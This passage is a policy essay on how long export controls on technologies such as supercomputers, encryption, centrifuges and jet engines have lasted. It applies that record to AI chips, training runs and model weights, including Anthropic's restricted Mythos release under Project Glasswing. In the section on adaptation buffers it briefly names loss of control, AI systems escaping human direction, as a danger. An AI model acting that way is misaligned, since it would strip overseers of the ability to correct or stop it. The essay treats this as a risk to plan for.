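| Frontier training runs | 2024 | Partly working; a 10^26 limit misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models | 2 so far | Better algorithms | A developer's total compute |
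| Model weights | 2025 | Rule dropped before it applied | 0 | Open models of similar ability | Compute to run many copies |

An end date marks roughly when a buyer the policy targeted could get the input, or a good enough substitute, without a licence. The supercomputer date is 1999, when the Commerce Department's advisers reported powerful clusters made from uncontrolled parts. The drone date is 2014, when Saudi Arabia found a willing seller. The centrifuge dates follow Kemp's judgement, and the encryption date follows Diffie and Landau's.

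Repeal dates don't reliably show when a window closed, because governments tend to keep rules that have stopped working. The encryption limits outlasted their effect by about ten years. The United States loosened its interpretation of the missile regime six years after Saudi Arabia found a seller. In 2006, seven years after the advisers' report, US law still used MTOPS in its reporting rules for computers. The centrifuge secrecy agreement was still in effect in 2015, at least 25 years after most countries became able to build a basic centrifuge.

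The start dates are just as open to argument. Counting from the first numerical speed limit, in 1991, would cut the fifty years for computers to eight. Much of encryption's forty years passed before many people outside government wanted it. The rules on DNA and training runs also have a different purpose, since they mostly make companies check or report and do not ration the input. The table's figures are precise enough to tell decades from months, but their average would mean little.

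### Four patterns and their exceptions

Physical goods with few makers usually stay controllable longer than information. China still cannot get enough advanced chips, while anyone can download a strong AI model. Encryption is an exception. Although people could copy it, officials restricted it for about forty years by controlling the finished products of a few American companies while demand was low. Small drones are an exception in the other direction, because they are physical goods but too many factories make them for controls to last. The number of makers seems to matter more than whether the input is an object or a file.

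Civilian demand usually speeds the erosion of control. It put personal computers on millions of desks and cheap quadcopters in shops, and it gave software companies a reason to lobby against the encryption rules. In DNA synthesis, it has partly helped to preserve control, because cheap mail-order genes gave laboratories less reason to buy their own synthesizers.

Thresholds tend to become outdated faster than officials revise them. Workstations passed the 1991 limit on computer speed within about two years, and a researcher found a 40-bit encryption key three years after officials agreed to the 40-bit limit. The missile regime's limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres have lasted much better because they describe what a weapon must do, which has changed little since 1987. The regime lost control of drones because countries outside it sold them. Officials can also revise a threshold too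 quickly. Between 1996 and 2002, Washington raised its computer limit almost twice as fast as the Stanford team had expected uncontrolled machines to improve.

When control of one input fails, another input is often still scarce. American officials moved from controlling chip shipments to controlling rented computing, and a government that loses control of model weights can still limit the chips that run them. But another country may control the next scarce input. China, for example, has the most control over drone parts.

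Sometimes a government loses its leverage. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) reports that American companies held about 75 percent of the world satellite market before the United States brought satellites under new military export rules in 1998, and less than half by 2012. Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites that fell outside the American rules and could often charge more for them. European makers might have gained ground anyway, but in a government survey, 35 percent of nearly 1,000 respondents said they had lost sales of space products or services because of the rules.

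### Two inputs that stayed scarce

These cases are a biased sample. Supercomputers and encryption are famous partly because the controls on them did not last, while controls that work for decades attract less attention. Anyone who looked only at such cases would conclude that every chokepoint disappears within a generation or two. Weapons-grade nuclear material and high-performance jet engines are evidence against that conclusion.

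Fewer countries hold weapons-usable uranium or plutonium than a generation ago. *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled* (Tabirian, 2016) quotes former US senator Sam Nunn's count of 52 countries in 1992 and 35 at the start of 2010. NTI lists 22 with at least a kilogram in 2026, though the counts may use different cut-offs. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's highly enriched uranium at about 1,240 tonnes. Countries without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of it, all under international safeguards. Nearly all the rest belongs to a few governments that guard it themselves, and there is no ordinary consumer market for it. The amount needed for a weapon has not fallen either, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one device. But the world's stock is about 50,000 times that amount, so losing even a tiny fraction would matter. Physics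 Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 known incidents of all kinds since 1993, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Few trafficking cases involve bomb material. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier count of 290 cases, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Undetected thefts would not appear in either count. Controls have worked better against theft and purchase than against production, since Pakistan and North Korea made their own material.

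Jet engines have stayed scarce even when companies were willing to sell the technology. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) recounts that in 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. People expected production to begin in about ten years, but it took until 2013. China's engines have historically been about thirty years behind Western ones, partly because its engineers lack the tacit knowledge that comes from long apprenticeships. Its factories also depend on imported machine tools, and *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”* (Aakash) counts only four makers of the furnaces for casting turbine blades. China began developing its most advanced fighter engine, the WS-15, in the late 1990s, but *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the new fighters on display in December still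 used the older WS-10. In civil aviation, China's C919 airliner flies on a Franco-American engine, and the United States suspended exports of that engine for a time in 2025. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* links a 35 percent fall in deliveries by the C919's maker this year to tighter access to Western engines and electronics. Regulators may certify a Chinese replacement engine in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), but more flight tests on the airliner would follow.

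The engine case is better evidence about technical difficulty than about export controls. China had a licence, machinery and help from Rolls-Royce, and later worked closely with Russian engineers. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighters. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replies that they neglect the arms trade, and that export controls exist because technical barriers alone are not high enough. Both explanations can apply to different parts of an aircraft. China needed 37 years to make the Spey, which supports Gilli and Gilli's explanation in the case of engines.

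Civilian demand has also helped existing jet engine makers. Rolls-Royce earned about 2.5 times as much from commercial engines as from military ones in 2021, and having both businesses helped it survive lean years in either. A large civilian market brings in more suppliers where newcomers can enter easily, but in jet engines it has mainly supported the companies that already know how to make them.

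Even this chokepoint has partly eroded. China has met the fixed target of building fighter engines that work, though it still trails at the frontier. According to FlightGlobal, Steve Russell, an executive at GE Aerospace, said that Chinese engines run for hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones for thousands, but that China is "catching up". His company wants money for its next engine, so he has a reason to stress the threat, but not to exaggerate the weakness of Chinese engines.

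### When denial works

Several researchers have compared technologies to find when denial succeeds. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami asks how much of the supply chain the controlling countries hold and how well they cooperate. Nuclear technology scores high on both. Supercomputers score high on supply but low on cooperation, because Goswami treats the American refusal to sell to India as mostly unilateral. Many governments take part in biotechnology controls, but there are too many scattered suppliers. The encryption controls had neither a strong hold on supply nor good cooperation.

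The two questions are useful, but the answers don't fit the scheme neatly. Fourteen of Kemp's twenty countries developed weapons-capable centrifuges unaided, so nuclear controls had a large gap. GAO found that Japanese and European computer makers worked under controls similar to the American ones. Goswami says the encryption rules were more symbolic than restrictive, while Diffie and Landau say they succeeded for forty years. A technology can also change categories as suppliers appear or allies change their minds.

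Chipmaking equipment gives a clearer comparison, because the industry stayed the same while cooperation changed. CNAS cites a 2002 GAO finding that American limits on sales to China were ineffective, largely because European and Japanese companies kept selling machines less than two generations behind the best. Today the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, withholds them from China, and lacking them is one of China's main handicaps. These machines are also much harder to copy than those of 2002, so cooperation is not the only reason for the difference.

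Success also depends on the target. Goswami finds that denial works least well against countries with strong research and willing partners, and best against countries with neither. The example of complete success is Iraq in the 1980s, but Iraq faced intelligence operations and eventually war as well as export controls, so it is poor evidence that export controls work on their own. Hymans blames Iraq's failure on bad management, and inspectors found its centrifuge programme only after the 1991 war.

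Gallagher and colleagues use a longer list of seven considerations. They ask whether a technology is hardware or software, how hard it is to make, how far it has spread, and how large its civilian market is. They also ask what it disrupts, which people and governments have a stake in it, and how much further the science could go. Of the five emerging technologies they examined, only hypersonic weapons seemed both feasible and desirable to deny, and only if the aim was to limit how many countries had them. Computer vision, the closest to today's AI, had already spread too widely and was too software-based to deny.

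In 2023, the most powerful interested parties were expected to regard controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. That judgement treats AI as a single technology. It fits published model weights well, since a rival needs only one copy and nobody can recall it, but it fits chips badly, because a rival needs huge numbers of them and they come from a few companies in cooperating countries.

None of these studies offers a proper test. The researchers chose their own cases and judged success partly from the outcome, and few can say what would have happened without controls. But they agree that controls work better when supply is concentrated, suppliers cooperate and the target cannot quickly build its own version. For advanced chips, supply is highly concentrated, suppliers cooperate fairly well, and a target would be unable to build its own for only a limited time.

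### Where AI departs from precedent

In most of the older cases, either the requirement or the supply changed quickly, but not both. A basic centrifuge stayed much the same while engineers elsewhere became more skilled. Ordinary computers got faster, but the speed needed for a military task fell only slowly. In AI, computing is getting cheaper, and the amount needed for a given ability is also shrinking.

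The model from the first section shows how much difference this makes. For supercomputers, the combined rate g + h was about 0.28 a year if military requirements stayed fixed. For AI training, take a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed, which makes h about 1.10, and computing per dollar that doubles every two years, which makes g about 0.35. A tenfold gap would then close as follows:

Supercomputers: T = ln(10) / 0.28 ≈ 8.2 years

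AI training: T = ln(10) / 1.45 ≈ 1.6 years

The slowest estimate of algorithmic progress in the section on training runs would give 2.3 years, and the fastest about six months. Even 2.3 years is less than a third of the supercomputer figure.

The supercomputer frontier also kept moving, and the Stanford team hoped to keep the fastest half of the leading machines out of reach. But AI developers are advancing the frontier in their field very quickly and at great expense, with record training runs growing more than fourfold a year. By contrast, most jet engines in Western combat aircraft date from Cold War designs, according to FlightGlobal, so China has spent decades chasing a fairly slow target. The West kept its lead in engines because the work is difficult. In AI, much of the lead depends on the leaders' continued spending, and it would shrink if they slowed down while others kept going.

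Unlike a centrifuge, an AI model can help a rival build another. The rival can train on the model's answers, and a capable model can also write software for domestic chips or help researchers find cheaper training methods. If such help doubled h in the calculation above, the tenfold gap would close in about eleven months instead of nineteen. This help should shorten the window for any fixed capability. It could either narrow or widen the gap at the frontier, because the leaders can use it too, and they have better models and more chips to run them on.

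### Which AI chokepoint should last longest

Against a rival government, chips should last longest, frontier training runs should come second and model weights should fail first.

Advanced chips have the most in common with jet engines. Both require tacit knowledge, specialised tools and long chains of suppliers. China is worse placed in chips in one respect, since it could buy the best Western machine tools for its engine factories but cannot buy EUV machines. But chips are a weaker chokepoint in another respect, because a buyer can link several poor chips to do the work of one good one, though this is slower and uses more electricity, whereas several short-lived engines cannot replace a durable one. The chip window is therefore likely to be shorter than the engine window, and 2030 to 2035 remains a reasonable estimate of when it will close. Goswami expects China to reach parity in about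 a decade, but gives no calculation.

Frontier training runs depend on those chips, so they can stay scarce about as long as the hardware does. They rank second because better algorithms offer another way around the control, and because a rule that counts operations in one run can miss much of a developer's work. A developer with a hundredth of the original budget needs twice as long to close the hundredfold gap as it would to close the tenfold gap above. It could therefore match a fixed capability in about one to five years, with a central estimate of about three.

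Model weights come last because once one good copy is public, there is no scarcity left to control. An open model is likely to match a new closed one six to ten months after its release, and a leak could make the closed model's own weights public in a day.

The order is more certain than the dates, but political decisions could change both. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing model weights, and the US government could license the sale of millions of powerful chips to China.

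The ranking also does not apply to small groups, which need only a few rented chips to run a published model. Their main obstacle is the weights, even though weights are the weakest of the three chokepoints.

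## When to act, and what to do with the time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem governments often face in deciding when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

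Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing policies that would be easy to correct if they turned out wrong. Controls on model weights are easy to correct in only one direction, because a government can lift a restriction at any time but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

A dangerous AI ability usually appears in a closed model months before anyone can download an equivalent, so officials have some time to study the harm before the ability spreads. People disagree about what to do with that time.

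### Four positions on dangerous AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, much as they do with bomb material. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect the weights of the most capable models, and encourage AI companies to block harmful requests, as DNA synthesis companies screen orders. The proposal's main strength is that rival powers share an interest in it, since terrorists threaten all of them. The nuclear record also offers some support, because the number of countries holding weapons-usable uranium or plutonium has fallen by more than half since 1992.

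Toner replies with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to permanently block access to a given AI ability would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year.

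Toner would use the delay as an adaptation buffer, a period for preparing defences. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking, plan for recovery from large attacks, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. They could lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying wide access or by recognising a danger sooner. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. The American rule on buying synthetic DNA will not take full effect until October 2027, so this defence alone will have taken more than two years.

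Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together. She also excludes loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Societies have often adapted to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. A buffer also depends on the new model being safe in its developer's hands while everyone else prepares, and it would not be safe if the developer lost control of it.

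Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a fuller account of how societies adapt. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, as in their example of an attack on critical infrastructure:

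- Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through better detection of intrusions and agreements to prosecute attackers across borders.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example through AI-assisted security and shared warnings.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, through spare equipment, rapid repair and compensation.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" notes that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, so a rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to cover more and more developers. Adaptation works no matter who has the model, and it leaves useful applications alone. But it can be slow. In one of the paper's historical examples, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but over decades. The paper also applies its framework to a gradual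 loss of control to AI decision-makers, a danger that Toner thinks adaptation may not handle. It offers its examples to prompt ideas and does not claim that the particular measures would work.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan focus on the drawbacks of strong controls. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and even online access to closed ones, then do the same for the next technology.

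A recent American order had at least two of these features. On 12 June 2026 the US government, acting without Congress, suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone that day. The order burdened a company and its customers, including any who were using the models for defence. The government lifted it on 30 June.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They point to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They also concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the American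 government does badly. This is the main weakness of their proposal, because the defences it relies on may not get built.

They are right that no physical bottleneck will keep a given level of ability scarce for long, but chips are one at the frontier. They accept chip export controls as a modest measure and think testing before release could give defenders time. So the practical dispute is narrower than it sounds, and mostly about how much time controls can gain and what their drawbacks are. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a year or two of extra time.

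### The months before automated AI research

Her case for adaptation does not cover frontier targets, and much of the American debate over chips concerns one such target, recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI to write code and tune chips. Rhodium Group thinks AI cannot yet improve itself without human help but may be able to soon.

Anthropic and many others who favour strict controls believe that the American lead in compute matters most in the months before that point. If the first country to reach it pulls decisively ahead, the US might never regain a lead it lost shortly beforehand. They also argue, on safety grounds, that if the process is dangerous enough to warrant slowing down, American companies can do so only if China slows down too.

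Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, and others reply that automated research is one more step in ordinary progress. They argue that if its effects come gradually, no single period is decisive, and the harm from pushing China towards self-reliance matters more.

Progress so far looks gradual, but that is weak evidence about what will happen once AI research no longer involves people. If automated researchers still need chips for their experiments, a chip shortage would slow everyone, which favours Huang's view. But whoever had the most chips would then gain the most, which favours Anthropic's.

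The timing matters as much as the size of the effect. The chip window probably closes between 2030 and 2035. If full automation arrives before then, strict controls protect the American lead when it is most useful. If it arrives later, the United States will have paid for the controls, and encouraged Chinese production, without having a lead when automation arrives. The safety argument also depends on American companies slowing down at some point. If they use the whole lead to go faster, the controls add no time for safety work.

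### When a year of delay pays

A small invented example shows when delay is worth its cost. It uses five quantities:

- W is the number of years before attackers would get a new ability without any control.
- D is the number of years that a control adds.
- B is the number of years it takes to build a defence.
- C is the cost of the control for each year of delay.
- L is the yearly harm while attackers have the ability and the defence is unfinished.

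If defenders start at once, the period of exposure without a control is B − W, or zero if the defence is ready first. Call this gap G. A control can remove no more exposure than there is, so its net gain is

L × min(D, G) − C × D

where min(D, G) means the smaller of the two. Suppose that W is six months, B is eighteen months, L is $6 billion and C is $2 billion. The gap is then one year.

| Delay | Exposure left | Harm avoided | Cost of control | Net gain |
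|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 year | None | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 years | None | $6 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 years | None | $6 billion | $8 billion | −$2 billion |

The first year of delay is worth its cost because it closes the gap. Any further delay is wasted because the defence is already finished. If the control leads defenders to start a year later, a one-year delay is also wasted, since it leaves the exposure unchanged and still costs $2 billion.

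In practice nobody knows W. Suppose attackers are equally likely to get the ability at once or after a year, which still averages six months. The gap is then eighteen months or six. A one-year delay now gains $2.5 billion on average, while an eighteen-month delay gains $3 billion. A longer delay is worthwhile as long as the chance that the defence will still be unfinished when the control ends is greater than C/L, which here is one in three. If the control cost $4 billion a year, that chance would have to exceed two in three, and the best delay would be only six months. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to keep a cheap control for longer and an expensive one for less time.

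A government does better still if it can end the control on the day the defence is ready, rather than fixing the control's length in advance. The average gain then rises to $4 billion, the same as when the date was known.

This arithmetic is also the best answer Hendrycks and colleagues have to their critics. For an engineered pandemic, L could be so large that even a small chance of being unprepared would justify a long delay with serious drawbacks. But the control has to produce that delay, and with open models only months behind closed ones, a longer delay may not be possible without unreasonable sacrifices. Real defences also protect people in stages, so the gains would end less abruptly than they do in the table.

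### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a buffer of this kind on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

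Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over a thousand open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs in those projects lagged far behind discovery.

| Software | Date | Flaws found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox browser | May 2026 | 271 | 271 |
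| Open-source projects, serious flaws reported to maintainers | 22 May 2026 | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source projects, valid flaws in Anthropic's public ledger | 2 November 2026 | 5,276 | 217 |

The last row comes from Patrick Garrity's VulnCheck analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained only fifteen fixes. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly fifty years to repair the flaws they already knew about.

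The true pace is probably faster. Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches, and it said in May that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out the partners' own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by partners between April and July. This figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts discoveries, not repairs.

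In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's benchmarks suggest that it was better, but they mostly measure the separate skill of turning a flaw into a working attack.

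Both sides agree that people, not the model, set the pace of repair. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which left the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he started assessing, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided.

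Companies that repair their own code did much better. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model.

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened three levels of access to vetted security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In one test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the basic defensive level and none for teams licensed to simulate attacks. Small hospitals and schools, which are among the institutions Kapoor and Narayanan worry about most, are the least likely to have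 a team that can apply.

The buffer lasted about seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November matched Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open model to do so.

In the example's terms, an unrestricted release in April would have made W almost zero, and the restriction added a delay D of about seven months. Mozilla's B was shorter than D, so Firefox had enough time. For many volunteer projects B was much longer, and when the delay ended, the public record still listed most of the reported flaws as open. A few more months would have helped these projects little without more people to make repairs.

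It is unclear how much harm the remaining flaws will do. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published ones. Most may be of little use to attackers, or few attackers may have had a good enough model before November. Meanwhile, frontier models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested without their safeguards, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. Defenders now have to prepare for that ability while still fixing the flaws that earlier models exposed.

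### Four rules of timing

Officials should review thresholds on a fixed schedule that matches how fast the technology changes. The Stanford team recommended reviewing computer limits at least every twelve months. If the operations needed for a given AI ability fall threefold a year, a yearly review keeps a training threshold within a factor of three of its target. If they fall sixtyfold, the threshold drifts that far in about three months. Reviews should also cover the measure itself, and officials need the legal power to change both the measure and the number. Washington kept raising its computer limits while clusters were making the unit it used, MTOPS, obsolete, and the law made that unit hard to drop.

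Controls should also expire unless someone shows they still work. An expiry date might have ended the encryption limits years earlier. But a single period does not suit every technology. The National Academies panel's eight years would have been far too long for controls on computers of a given speed and too short for those on weapons-grade uranium, which still work after decades. Expiry can also leave a gap through neglect, as when the replacement for the 2024 DNA screening framework came fifteen months late. A safer rule would let a control continue for a short, fixed period while officials decide whether to renew it, and require published evidence for any longer renewal.

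For AI, governments can tie action to measured lags instead of guessing dates. In July 2026, AISI measured open models' lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. It described this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that the estimate might not hold for the latest jump in ability. The estimate did hold for Mythos 5, which an open model matched about five months after its release. A government could have used the July figure to set a repair deadline of October, the early end of the range.

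Such a trigger needs a test chosen in advance, preferably private and made up of long tasks, because the measured lag depends heavily on the test. The trigger should also take account of defence. When a new ability appears, repairs should start at once, and restrictions should end when the repairs are done or when an openly available equivalent makes them pointless.

The last rule is to prepare the next chokepoint before the current one fails. The United States took four years to extend its chip controls to rented computing, whereas the new rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers come earlier in that technology's spread. Preparation has to be discreet where buyers can stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

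Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because officials may prepare for the wrong substitute. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that new powers tend to become permanent. Governments can reduce both risks by settling the measurements, legal authority and expiry terms early, but not imposing the restriction until a trigger is met. To defend against hacking, they could also pay people to check and repair open-source software before the next model finds more flaws than volunteers can handle.
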